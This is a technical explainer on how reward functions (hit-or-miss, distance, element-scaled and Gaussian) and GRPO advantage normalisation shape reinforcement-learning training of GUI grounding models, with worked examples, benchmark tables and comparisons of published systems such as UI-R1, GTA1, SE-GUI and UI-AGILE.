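# Reward functions for training models to click on screens: hits, distance, box overlap and Gaussians

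## How a model is trained by reward to click on a screen

GUI grounding is the task of finding the position in a screenshot that an instruction refers to. A GUI, or graphical user interface, is the set of windows, menus, icons and buttons through which people use most software. A program that operates a computer through its screen and pointer has to do grounding at almost every step, and even with a sound plan it will fail if it clicks beside the button.

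Since 2025, several research groups have trained grounding models by reinforcement learning. The model produces clicks, a rule called the reward function gives each click a number, and training makes clicks with high numbers more likely. Some groups give 1 for a click inside the correct button and 0 for any other, while others score distance, overlap or position under a bell curve. How much this choice can matter depends on how the training procedure uses the number.

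### Screenshot in, coordinates out

A grounding model is a vision-language model, which is a language model that accepts images as well as text. It receives a screenshot and a short instruction, and it answers in text. *GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes the answer as either a point, given as two numbers, or a box, given as four numbers that are the coordinates of two opposite corners. The centre of the box counts as the click.

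The model writes the coordinates as tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. *POINTS-GUI-G* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts every coordinate on a scale from 0 to 1 and keeps three decimals. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 special coordinate tokens, numbered 0 to 999. Both schemes divide each side of the screen into about a thousand steps, so on a display 3,840 pixels wide, one step is nearly four pixels.

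Some models write out a chain of reasoning before the coordinates, but this seems to do more harm than good for this task. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the reasoning grew longer, most of all when the target was text, and they switched to a prompt that asks for the box straight away. Zhao and colleagues also leave the reasoning out. The whole answer in systems like these is a handful of tokens, nearly all coordinates.

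The older way to teach the task is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce annotated answers token by token. This suits clicking slightly poorly, because if the annotated coordinate is 500, then 501 counts as wrong, even though clicking there would press the same button. Reinforcement learning doesn't require an exact copy, but it still needs annotation, usually a rectangle, called the target box, around the element that should be clicked.

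### How the benchmarks score a click

The usual test sets are ScreenSpot and its two successors, ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro. According to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026), ScreenSpot and ScreenSpot-v2 each contain 1,272 instructions for mobile, desktop and web screens, and ScreenSpot-Pro contains 1,581 high-resolution samples from 23 professional applications. ScreenSpot-v2 corrects labels in ScreenSpot; its makers re-annotated 11.3% of the samples, according to *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026).

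All three count a click as a hit if it falls inside the target box and as a miss otherwise, and accuracy is the share of hits. The evaluation script that *Bel* (2026) reuses from an earlier model, GUI-R1, requires the click to lie strictly inside the box and checks only the point, ignoring the action name the model writes next to it. A miss by one pixel counts the same as a miss by half the screen, and a click outside the annotated box counts as a miss even when it would also have worked.

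Models have little room left to improve on ScreenSpot-v2, where Yuan and colleagues report scores of 93 to 96% for the three strongest open models they tested. Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro still vary widely between models. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model at 92.7% without tools, and Yu and colleagues got 93.2% in their own run.

| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 (%) | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | Reported by |
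|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9 | 93.2 | Yu and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 92.7 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 87.3 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 76.9 | OpenAI |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 96.3 | – | Yuan and colleagues |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 95.7 | 59.9 | Zhao and colleagues |
| GroundAnything (4B) | 95.6 | 76.0 | Yu and colleagues |
| GTA1-7B | 93.4 | – | Yuan and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.1 | – | Yuan and colleagues |
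| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.7 | 56.9 | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.7 | 49.9 | Zhao and colleagues |

The last three rows give scores for the same model, yet they differ by 2 points on ScreenSpot-v2 and by 7 on ScreenSpot-Pro, presumably because the prompts, image sizes and code that reads the answers differ. A small gap between scores from different papers is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

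Cropping or zooming into the screenshot at test time raises ScreenSpot-Pro scores further. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) reports that a method for picking out regions to inspect more closely raises Qwen3-VL's score by 13.9 points, to 68.7%. The published results collected in *MHVF* (2026) include 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with step-by-step cropping and 80.1% for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B with zooming. Such gains come from how the model is used, so they are not evidence about the reward that trained it.

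### One step of training

The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from the DeepSeekMath work on mathematical reasoning. To illustrate one step, suppose the screen measures 1000 by 1000 pixels, with x counted from the left edge and y from the top. The target is a button whose box runs from (400, 280) to (600, 320), so it is 200 pixels wide and 40 high and covers 0.8% of the screen.

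The model first answers the same prompt N times. Because it samples its tokens at random from its own probabilities, the answers differ. N is often 8, a size that Zhao and colleagues found to be a good balance between effect and cost. Next, the reward function gives each answer a number, r_1 to r_N. The algorithm then turns each reward into an advantage, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

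A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_N)) / std(r_1, …, r_N)

Suppose three of the eight clicks land in the button, and the reward is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each hit has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each miss has (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. Advantages calculated this way always sum to zero.

Last comes the update. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that every token of an answer with a positive advantage becomes more probable and every token of an answer with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to the size of the advantage. It limits how much one batch of answers can do. Writing ρ for a token's new probability divided by its old one, the algorithm maximises, summed over tokens,

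min(ρ · A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i)

where clip holds ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, the value that Yu and colleagues use, nothing more is gained from a good answer's token once its probability has risen by 20%, or from a bad answer's token once it has fallen by 20%.

Clipping restrains each step, but many small steps can still take a model far from where it began. The KL penalty discourages this by subtracting β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the objective. This divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before this training. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point and reduces the reward's influence. Yu and colleagues don't use this penalty, and the objective that Zhao and colleagues print doesn't include it. Yuan and colleagues use it with a β of only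 0.001 in GUI-Libra, a training recipe for agents that navigate over several steps.

A few hundred such updates can noticeably improve accuracy. Yuan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with 396 updates and a reward for hits, which raised its accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 from 75.0% to an average of 80.5%. On an online shop absent from the training data, however, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.6%.

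### What the advantage formula keeps and what it discards

If all N answers get the same reward, every numerator in the formula is zero, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, although a KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls it towards the reference copy. When only hits are rewarded, this happens on buttons so easy that every click lands and on icons so hard that none does.

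Researchers filter their data accordingly. Zhao and colleagues run the starting model eight times on each task and keep tasks with a pass rate between 0% and 75%. Yuan and colleagues dropped every item on which the starting model hit the box in all eight samples, which cut their training set from 1,745 items to 1,589. They note that these items carry no gradient under any of the rewards they compare, because all of those rewards give full marks anywhere in the box. A reward that varies inside the box would still give the eight hits different scores, and one that varies outside it would do the same for eight misses. Much of the case for dense rewards, which vary with how near a prediction is to the target or how well it matches, is based on these differences in score.

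Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the rewards' scale, so multiplying all the rewards in a group by ten does not change the advantages. Adding five to each reward does not change them either, because only relative differences within the group count. If three of eight answers have a reward of 0.51 and five have 0.50, the mean is 0.50375, the standard deviation is about 0.00484, and the advantages are +1.29 and −0.77, the same as in the group with three hits and five misses. (Implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator, which hardly changes this.) A reward difference of one hundredth therefore influences training as strongly as the difference between pressing the button and missing it.

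Dense rewards let the model learn from groups in which a hit-or-miss reward would score every click the same. But they also rarely produce ties, so even in a group of eight perfectly good clicks, positions a few pixels apart get full-sized positive and negative advantages. Whether this makes the model more accurate or wastes training is an empirical question.

The same division also shifts weight between prompts. With rewards of 1 and 0, a group's standard deviation is largest when half the clicks hit, and it shrinks as the group approaches agreement:

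| Hits among 8 clicks | Standard deviation | Advantage of a hit | Advantage of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.48 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

A lone hit on a hard target therefore pushes the model strongly towards that click, and a lone miss on an easy target pushes it strongly away. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a difficulty bias. They think extra weight on hard prompts is desirable, so they add it by multiplying each prompt's objective by a factor that is larger when the target is small relative to the screen.

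The scale of each part matters when a reward is the sum of several parts. The formula standardises only the total, so the part that varies most within the group dominates the advantages, whatever its importance. Yu and colleagues guard against this by first standardising each part within the group. They then add the results with fixed weights (0.7 and 0.3 for the two parts of their box reward) and standardise the sum.

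### No slope at the click

It is tempting to picture a dense reward as a hill with the button at its summit and the click rolling uphill. GRPO does not work that way. Leaving the clipping aside, the direction of the update is the average over the group of

A_i × ∇ log π(answer_i)

where π(answer_i) is the probability that the model gives to the answer it sampled, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's weights. The reward enters only through A_i, as a finished number. No step of the algorithm differentiates the reward with respect to x or y, and none could do so directly, since the coordinates are sampled tokens and the reward function scores them only after the model has written them.

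If a sampled answer with y = 330 gets a higher reward than one with y = 400, the update makes the tokens for 330 more likely and those for 400 less likely. The update doesn't indicate that 310 would be even better. To learn that, the model has to sample something near 310 or generalise from what it has learned on other screens. Training would hardly change if a smooth reward were replaced by a staircase with a thousand tiny steps, even though the staircase's derivative is zero almost everywhere.

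When a paper says that a dense reward gives smooth gradients, the claim is best read as meaning that the reward ranks clicks that a hit-or-miss reward would score the same. This advantage depends on which clicks the model samples. If the bell curve is so narrow that all eight clicks fall in its flat tail, their rewards are nearly equal, even though the curve is smooth everywhere. Dividing by the standard deviation of the eight rewards may then inflate the small differences that remain.

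Rewards therefore differ in how they rank a set of clicks and how far apart they score them. The examples below apply each reward to the same five clicks on the button above.

| Name | Position | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Centre click | (500, 300) | at the exact centre of the button |
| Corner click | (595, 317) | inside, 5 pixels from the right edge and 3 from the bottom |
| Edge click | (500, 278) | 2 pixels above the top edge |
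| Low click | (500, 420) | 100 pixels below the bottom edge |
| Far click | (900, 800) | 300 pixels to the right of the button and 480 below it |

Rewards that compare boxes need a size as well as a position, so the same five points serve as the centres of predicted boxes with stated sizes.

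## Rewarding a click that lands inside the target

The simplest reward for a click is the rule that the benchmarks already use. For a click at (x, y) and a target box running from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂),

r = 1 if x₁ ≤ x ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y ≤ y₂, and r = 0 otherwise.

The point-in-box reward is 1 if a click lands inside the target and 0 otherwise. On the example button, the centre and corner clicks score 1, while the edge, low and far clicks score 0.

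Papers disagree only about whether a click on the target's border is a hit. Zhao and colleagues count it as one. *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses strict inequalities, as the GUI-R1 test script does, so the same click is a miss. This hardly matters on a large button, but an icon four coordinate steps wide and four high has 25 positions that count as hits with the border and 9 without it. A model could therefore earn reward in training for clicks that a stricter test scores as misses.

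### A predicted point or the centre of a predicted box

If the model answers with a pair of coordinates, the rule applies to them directly. If it answers with a box, the rule applies to the centre, whose coordinates are the averages of the left and right edges and of the top and bottom edges. *GUI-G²* (2025), a paper that proposes Gaussian rewards, describes this centre test as the standard evaluation criterion.

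The box version leaves the model free to choose a box of any size, because the reward depends only on where the box's centre falls. A box that fits the example button exactly, a box two pixels wide around (500, 300), and a box from (0, 0) to (1000, 600) all score 1, since all three are centred at (500, 300). In the GUI-G1 experiments, boxes trained this way shrank. In *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026), the model gives both a click point, which is scored by the point-in-box rule, and a separate box, which earns a reward for overlap.

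### From UI-R1 to POINTS-GUI-G

In spring 2025, Lu, Chai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO to choose actions on phone screens (*UI-R1*). Their reward gives one point each for the right type of action, a click inside the target box, and the required output format. Earlier work on locating objects in images had rewarded overlap between the predicted and correct boxes. Lu and colleagues scored the click instead because an agent has to perform the right action, and outlining the element is at most a means to that.

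Training used only 136 tasks, 101 of them clicks, with eight answers per task and eight passes through the data. It took about eight hours on eight consumer graphics cards, and accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 11.8% to 17.8%. The gain on ScreenSpot was larger, but the training clicks came from the mobile part of that benchmark.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-R1*, then trained on 3,000 examples from phones, desktops and the web. Their reward is 0.2 times a format reward plus 0.8 times the sum of three accuracy rewards, for the action type, the click point and any typed text. The 3B model scored 25.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro when trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 13.8% when they fine-tuned it on the same examples with supervised learning.

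On a pure grounding task, both sums usually work out the same as rewarding the hit alone. If all the answers are well formed, name a click and correctly leave the text field empty, a hit scores 3 and a miss 2 under the UI-R1 reward, compared with 2.6 and 1.8 under the GUI-R1 reward. Shifting or rescaling the rewards doesn't change GRPO's advantages, so they are the same as with rewards of 1 and 0. The training curves of Luo and colleagues fit this explanation, since the format reward levelled off early and most of the later differences between answers came from the accuracy reward.

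In *GTA1*, Yang and colleagues (2025) dropped the extra parts of the reward and rewarded only clicks inside the target. They started from two models already trained to operate screens, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and OpenCUA-32B, and sampled eight clicks for each of 70,000 training items. Training needed about 250 updates, which took two days on 16 H100 processors for the smaller model. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 89.7% to 92.4% on ScreenSpot-v2, and the larger one's rose from 55.3% to 63.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Because a misplaced box produces wrong rewards, they first ran an element detector over each screenshot and discarded any item whose annotated box had an IoU below 0.3 with every detected element.

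Zhao and colleagues used the same formula in 2026 for POINTS-GUI-G, whose base model had little grounding ability. They taught it the task by supervised fine-tuning, then switched to GRPO, on synthetic screens with several application windows piled on a desktop background. The tasks became harder as training went on, and the average reward rose steadily and then levelled off.

| System | What earns reward | Starting model | Training items for RL |
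|---|---|---|---|
| UI-R1 | hit + action type + format | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 136 |
| GUI-R1 | 0.8 × (hit + action type + text) + 0.2 × format | Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B | 3,000 |
| GTA1 | hit | UI-TARS-1.5-7B and OpenCUA-32B | 70,000 |
| POINTS-GUI-G | hit | POINTS-1.5 with a Qwen3-8B language model, after supervised training | – |

These results show that the reward works with very different amounts of data, but not that it works better than the alternatives, since the starting models, data and prompts also differ.

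### The case for counting hits

The expected value of this reward is the probability that a sampled click hits the target. Its average over the training items is the model's accuracy when it samples its answers. Rewards for distance or overlap are proxies that a model can increase without hitting more targets. *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding* justifies the binary reward on the basis that it matches the success criterion, and *GuirlVG* (2025), which compares several output formats and rewards, recommends it for similar reasons.

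The point-in-box reward also has no parameters to tune. It takes its tolerance from the annotated box, so a wide button allows more error than a small icon. By contrast, a reward for clicking within k pixels of the centre needs a value for k, which *GuirlVG* sets to 80 in one experiment. The continuous reward in *UI-AGILE* (2025) has a constant that controls how quickly the score falls with distance from the centre. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAI-UI Technical Report*, kept the binary rule for its simplicity after dense rewards performed similarly.

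Yang and colleagues add that the hit reward, unlike supervised training on centre points, doesn't penalise harmless deviations from the centre. They still prompt the 7B model for the centre point, although a click anywhere inside the element earns the reward.

### The case against

If the five example clicks formed one group, the mean reward would be 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49. The two hits would have an advantage of +1.22 and the three misses −0.82. Training would therefore push down the probability of the edge click, two pixels above the button, as strongly as that of the far click, hundreds of pixels away. *GUI-G²* criticises this equal treatment of near and far misses. *UI-AGILE* objects to giving the same reward to clicks on the edge of the box and in its centre.

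GRPO weakens both objections because it compares several clicks, while the objections concern only one. The example button runs from y = 280 to y = 320. Suppose the model's clicks always land between the button's left and right edges, but their vertical positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 pixels.

| Average vertical position | Probability of a hit | Chance of at least one hit in eight |
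|---|---|---|
| 300 (centre) | 0.95 | nearly 1 |
| 310 (inside) | 0.84 | nearly 1 |
| 320 (bottom edge) | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| 330 (10 pixels below) | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| 350 (30 pixels below) | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Every click inside the button earns the same reward, but the average reward still rises from 0.50 to 0.95 as the average click position moves from the edge to the centre. Training therefore moves the clicks inwards as long as some of them land outside the button. Once the model is precise enough, this stops. With a standard deviation of 2 pixels, clicks around y = 312 almost never miss, so training no longer moves them towards the centre, and moving them there wouldn't raise the benchmark score.

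The model can also learn when its aim is slightly off. If it aims 10 pixels too low, at least one click still hits in three out of four groups of sampled clicks, and the update reinforces those hits. The reward's main weakness is with targets that none of the sampled clicks reach. A model that aims 30 pixels too low almost never hits, so it learns almost nothing.

Many such misses probably happen because the model picks the wrong element, not because it clicks imprecisely. *VISTA* (2026) notes that interface elements are often small, crowded and similar to one another. A model that mistakes one icon for its neighbour may put all eight clicks on the wrong icon. It isn't obvious that a reward should then favour whichever of two wrong icons is closer to the target.

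### How often every click scores the same

Let p be the probability that one sampled click hits. Eight samples are independent draws, so the probability that all eight hit is p⁸, and the probability that all eight miss is (1 − p)⁸. Either way the group carries no signal, and the chance of that is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Hit probability p | Chance that all eight rewards are equal |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.85 |
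| 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.008 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 0.98 | 0.85 |

Sampling more clicks helps but takes a lot of compute. At p = 0.02, a group needs 35 samples before the chance that they all miss drops below one half.

Lu and colleagues report that the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B hit 90.5% of text targets on phone screens in ScreenSpot, but only 1.4% of icons in the creative software of ScreenSpot-Pro. If the model hit every item with a probability equal to its category's average, about 45% of groups for the phone text and 89% for the icons would carry no signal. The true shares would be higher, because items within a category differ in difficulty. For example, if a model always hit half the items in a set and never hit the rest, its accuracy would be 50%, but no group would carry a signal.

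The problem can also grow during training. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) tracked groups with equal rewards while training phone agents and found that their share persisted and tended to increase. The paper's explanation is that the model becomes consistently right on some prompts and consistently wrong on others, so binary scoring is not the whole cause. A dense reward doesn't help either if all eight answers are the same coordinates, because they all get the same score.

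### Dropping the items that carry no signal

One approach is to keep the reward and filter the training data. Luo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each example ten times and removed those with an estimated accuracy of 0 or 1. This left about 140,000 of some 14 million grounding and other low-level examples, and 1,500 of about 30,000 high-level ones. They then drew 1,500 of the remaining low-level examples to match the number of high-level ones. The reward rose within a few updates on the filtered data, but took much longer to rise on unfiltered data and levelled off lower. Some of this gain may come from removing bad annotations, since examples with a wrong box also tend to have an accuracy of 0.

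Filtering can also happen during training. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents on whole tasks, excludes any group whose attempts all succeeded or all failed. This filter adapts as the model improves, but the excluded attempts still take time to sample.

Zhao and colleagues keep tasks with a hit rate of 0% to 75% over eight attempts, but don't specify whether a task at exactly 0% stays. Their stated aim of avoiding zero gradients suggests that it should go, because a task with no hits will probably produce another all-miss group. But eight attempts give only a rough measure. A target that the model hits one time in ten shows no hits in 43% of such trials, so a filter that excludes 0% also discards targets from which the model could learn. The 75% limit removes tasks with seven hits in eight, although these still carry a signal, presumably to concentrate training on harder tasks.

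Lu and colleagues did nearly the opposite and kept only tasks that the starting model had got wrong. This worked better than choosing tasks at random. A wrong answer doesn't mean that the model can never hit the target, since it may miss that target only half the time.

Pass rates go out of date as the model learns, and they may not carry over to another model. Luo and colleagues used the 7B model's rates to pick the data for the 3B model as well. More fundamentally, filtering saves computation but teaches the model nothing about the targets it removes, including many of the tiny icons it most needs to improve on. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) makes the same point about agents in general, that a group of failures contains no success to reinforce.

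*VISTA* keeps GRPO but tries to recover some of these targets by building each group from several views of the same screenshot, so that the group no longer depends on one view in which every click misses. It also supplies a correct coordinate as an extra training signal, but only when the model has already produced a click with the maximum reward, so the model still learns nothing from a target it misses in every view.

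## Rewarding closeness to the target's centre

A distance reward is higher the closer a click lands to the target. The edge click, 2 pixels above the example button, scores more than a click at the other end of the screen, while the point-in-box reward gives both 0. The published formulas differ in how they measure the distance, whether they divide it by the size of the screen or the size of the element, and whether they add a bonus for a hit. These choices determine whether a near miss can outscore a hit and how much a few pixels matter on a small icon.

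### Distance as a share of the screen

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Grounding for GUI Agents via Self-Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that still works early in training, when all the clicks in a group often miss. For their model, SE-GUI, they divide the horizontal error by the screen's width W and the vertical error by its height H. They then combine the two into an ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance:

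d = √( ((x − c_x)/W)² + ((y − c_y)/H)² )

Here (c_x, c_y) is the centre of the target box. The largest value that d could take for this target, d_max, is the distance from the centre to the farthest corner of the screen. With u = d/d_max, the reward is

r = 1 + (1 − u)² for a hit, and r = (1 − u)² for a miss.

The edge click is 22 pixels above the button's centre, so d = 0.022. The corners farthest from (500, 300) are the two at the bottom, so d_max = √(0.5² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.860. This gives u ≈ 0.026 and a reward of about 0.95. Two pixels lower, on the button's border, the click would score 1.95. Every hit outscores every miss, because a hit always scores more than 1 and a miss scores at most 1. The full reward is twice this score, plus 1 for correct format.

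Dividing horizontal errors by the screen's width and vertical errors by its height weights the two directions unequally on screens that aren't square, whatever the target's shape. On a display of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, a vertical error is penalised as much as a horizontal error 1.8 times as long. On a phone held upright, horizontal errors are penalised more than vertical errors of the same length.

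The distance term suits the training data because Yuan, Zhang and colleagues dropped items that the starting model hit in all eight attempts but kept those it always missed. They also set an item's loss to zero unless the model's attention map has a clear peak inside the target box and is stronger there than on average across the screen. The map shows how strongly the model draws on each part of the screenshot as it writes its answer. This rule removes many cases in which the model's attention is on the wrong element, where closeness to the right one may be a poor guide anyway.

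### The formula in the paper and the formula in the code

The released SE-GUI code uses 1 − u² where the paper has (1 − u)². It also sets this term to zero if d is greater than 1, but that only happens when the click and the target are most of a screen apart. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, found the difference between the formulas when they reused the reward to compare training algorithms. They followed the code because it had produced the published models, and checked their own version against it on 500 random examples.

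Both curves start at 1 in the centre and end at 0 in the farthest corner, but they fall at different places. On the example screen they give the following values, leaving out the bonus for a hit:

| Distance from the centre (pixels) | Paper: (1 − u)² | Code: 1 − u² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.9999 |
| 20 | 0.954 | 0.9995 |
| 40 | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.986 |
| 300 | 0.424 | 0.878 |
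| 600 | 0.092 | 0.514 |

Near the target, the paper's curve falls by about 2u, almost in proportion to distance. The code's curve is nearly flat there and steepest far away. The edge click loses 0.05 under the paper's formula and 0.00065 under the code's, which is 77 times less.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not remove this difference, because the curves differ in shape as well as scale. Suppose seven clicks miss the button, landing 22, 24, 26 and so on up to 34 pixels above its centre, and an eighth lands 400 pixels below it. The stray click has an advantage of about −2.6 under either formula. Among the other seven, the advantages run from +0.44 for the closest to +0.32 for the farthest under the paper's formula, but only from +0.38 to +0.37 under the code's. The code's reward therefore trains the model to avoid the stray click but gives almost no signal about which of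 the other seven was best.

SE-GUI's published accuracy is therefore evidence about the reward 1 − u². Anyone who implements the paper's formula is training with a reward that is more sensitive to small errors.

### Leaving out the box

Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LPO*, use a simpler distance reward, with no bonus for a hit:

r_d = max(0, 1 − d/1000)

In this formula, d is the Euclidean distance from the click to a target point, and the box is not used. If the model chooses the wrong type of action, r_d is 0, and if an action needs several points, r_d is averaged over them. If the target point is the button's centre, the edge click scores 1 − 22/1000 = 0.978.

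A click 90 pixels to the right of the centre scores only 0.91, although it presses the button and the edge click does not. This happens because points with equal reward form a circle around the target point, while the example button is five times as wide as it is high. A circle that reaches the button's left and right ends also extends 80 pixels above and below it. Training with this reward can therefore push the model away from a hit and towards a miss.

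Hu and colleagues multiply r_d by a second reward, which depends on how much detail there is where the click lands. They divide the screenshot into small windows, matching the image patches their model processes, and calculate the entropy of the pixel intensities in each. Entropy measures how varied the intensities are and is zero for a window of a single colour. The second reward is the clicked window's entropy divided by the highest entropy of any window on the screen. The idea is that people mostly click on buttons and text, and rarely on blank areas.

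This factor can easily outweigh the distance. Close to the target, moving 5 pixels changes r_d by about half a percent, so a 1% difference in entropy between two neighbouring windows matters more. A click in the blank middle of an empty search field would also earn almost nothing, even if that field were the target.

### Why a hit needs a bonus

A reward based only on distance can also reward a model for clicking between two candidates. Suppose two similar icons are 200 pixels apart, and the model cannot tell which one the instruction means. If it always clicks one of them, it is exactly right half the time and 200 pixels off the other half, for an average of 100 pixels. If it clicks halfway between them, it is always 100 pixels off and never hits either icon.

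Without its bonus, and with a d_max equivalent to 860 pixels, the curve in the SE-GUI code gives an average reward of 0.973 for choosing an icon and 0.986 for clicking the gap between the two icons. Adding 1 for a hit raises the average for choosing an icon to 1.473 and leaves the gap at 0.986, so clicking the gap no longer earns more. The distance part of LPO gives 0.9 for both, but its entropy factor may help discourage clicking the gap, since the space between two icons is often blank.

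Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compress to Focus*, train agents on multi-step tasks and give the full reward within a fixed tolerance instead of adding a bonus for the box. They measure distance with both screen coordinates scaled from 0 to 1. The reward is 1 up to a distance τ_min, then falls linearly to a minimum at τ_max and stays there. The edge click, at a distance of 0.022, earns the full reward if τ_min is at least that large.

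Like the point-in-box reward, a flat top removes the pressure to aim at the exact centre. But a radius of 22 pixels would cover many misses around a small icon and leave out the ends of a wide button. A fixed radius fits better where the test also uses one. On AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks that Song and colleagues also train on, *UI-AGILE* counts a click as correct if it falls within 14% of the screen's width of the annotated point.

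Song and colleagues also want clicks close together because this saves memory. Their method crops earlier screenshots to the region around the annotated click and all the clicks that the model sampled, so a reward that brings those clicks closer together makes the crops smaller.

### Distance in units of the element

The reward in *UI-AGILE* divides the error by the size of the target instead of the screen:

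d_norm = max( |x − c_x| / half-width, |y − c_y| / half-height )

r = 1 + exp(−C · d_norm²) for a hit, and r = 0 for a miss.

The larger of the two errors is called the Chebyshev distance. It is 0 at the centre and 1 everywhere on the border of the target box, including the corners. Points at equal distance from the centre form a rectangle with the same proportions as the box. With Euclidean distance in the same units, the contours would be ellipses, and a click in a corner would score less than one in the middle of a side, although both are on the edge of the button.

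The constant C sets how quickly the reward falls. The paper uses C = 4, chosen by trying a range of values. A hit then earns 2 at the centre, 1.37 halfway to the border and 1.02 on the border. The edge click lies outside the box, so it scores 0 whatever its d_norm (here 22/20 = 1.1).

This reward distinguishes between hits but treats all misses alike, so a group in which every click misses still gives no training signal. When all eight clicks in a group miss, *UI-AGILE* crops the screenshot to 60% of its width and height, keeping the whole target inside, and the model tries again. The model gets up to four attempts, so the last crop can be as small as 22% of the original width and height. *UI-AGILE* picks each crop at random from several that contain the target, because crops centred on the target would teach the model to click in the middle of the image.

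These groups were common. In the first pass through the data, 38.2% of training steps needed cropping for at least one of their two items. Without cropping, the model would have learned nothing from between 19.1% and 38.2% of items.

*UI-AGILE* also has a use for central clicks that the benchmarks don't measure. At test time it can split a large screenshot into four overlapping parts and get a click from each. It then cuts out a small image around each click and has a second model pick the one that matches the instruction. The image shows an element better when the click is near its centre.

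Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-C²*, combine scaling by the element with partial credit for misses:

r = 0.6 · [1 for a hit, otherwise 0] + 0.4 · exp(−2 · (d/σ)²)

This click reward has a weight of 0.6 in the total reward, alongside 0.3 for box overlap and 0.1 for format. A hit always scores higher than a miss, because any hit gets at least 0.6 and any miss at most 0.4.

Li and colleagues do not define σ in this formula, but they write it as a function of the target box, which suggests that it measures the box's size. They also don't say here whether d is the distance to the box's centre or to its edge. In an appendix, where they calculate how difficult each training item is, d is the distance to the nearest edge and is 0 inside the box. If the reward uses the same d, every hit scores exactly 1 and the exponential only affects the scores of misses. The edge click, with d = 2, then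 scores 0.39 if σ is half the button's height and 0.40 if σ is half its diagonal. If d is the distance to the centre instead, the same click scores 0.04 with the first σ and 0.36 with the second.

Scaling the distance by the element's size suits this model because the model zooms in. It predicts a click and a box. If the box is small, it crops the image around the click and predicts again, up to twice. Zooming in enlarges the error and the element by the same factor, so d/σ stays the same. A distance divided by the size of the current image would change even if the click did not move on the screen.

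Li and colleagues also use the click reward to judge each zoom. The second and third clicks each get their own score, plus 0.5 times any improvement on the best earlier score, or minus 0.8 times any decline from it. Under the reading with edge distance and half the height, a model that moves from the edge click to a hit gets 1 + 0.5 × 0.61 ≈ 1.30 for the second click, and one that moves from a hit to the edge click gets 0.39 − 0.8 × 0.61 ≈ −0.09. With a reward for hits alone, a zoom that brought the click from far away to just beside the button would not count as an improvement. When selecting the training data, however, they kept only items that the starting model sometimes hit and sometimes missed. They list the loss of items that the model missed all eight times as a limitation.

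### Five pixels on a small icon

The choice between screen and element matters most for small targets on large screens. For example, if an icon of 16 by 16 pixels is in the middle of a display of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, a click 5 pixels to the right of the icon's centre is a hit, but one 4 pixels further right would miss. The table shows how much lower the reward is for the 5-pixel click than for a click at the exact centre.

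| Reward | Loss from the 5-pixel error |
|---|---|
| SE-GUI, formula in the paper | 0.0037 |
| SE-GUI, formula in the code | 0.0000034 |
| LPO, distance part, in pixels | 0.005 |
| *UI-AGILE* | 0.79 |

Five pixels are 0.13% of the screen's width but 63% of the way from the icon's centre to its border. A reward that divides the click's distance from the centre by the screen's size spreads a range of 1 over the whole distance to the farthest corner, so it barely changes over the few pixels that decide between a hit and a miss.

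GRPO can restore these differences because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight clicks hit the icon and differ only horizontally, the reward from the paper's formula for SE-GUI falls almost exactly in proportion to the distance from the centre. The advantages are then practically the same as if the formula had divided that distance by the icon's width or left it undivided. The same holds for eight near misses on a small icon.

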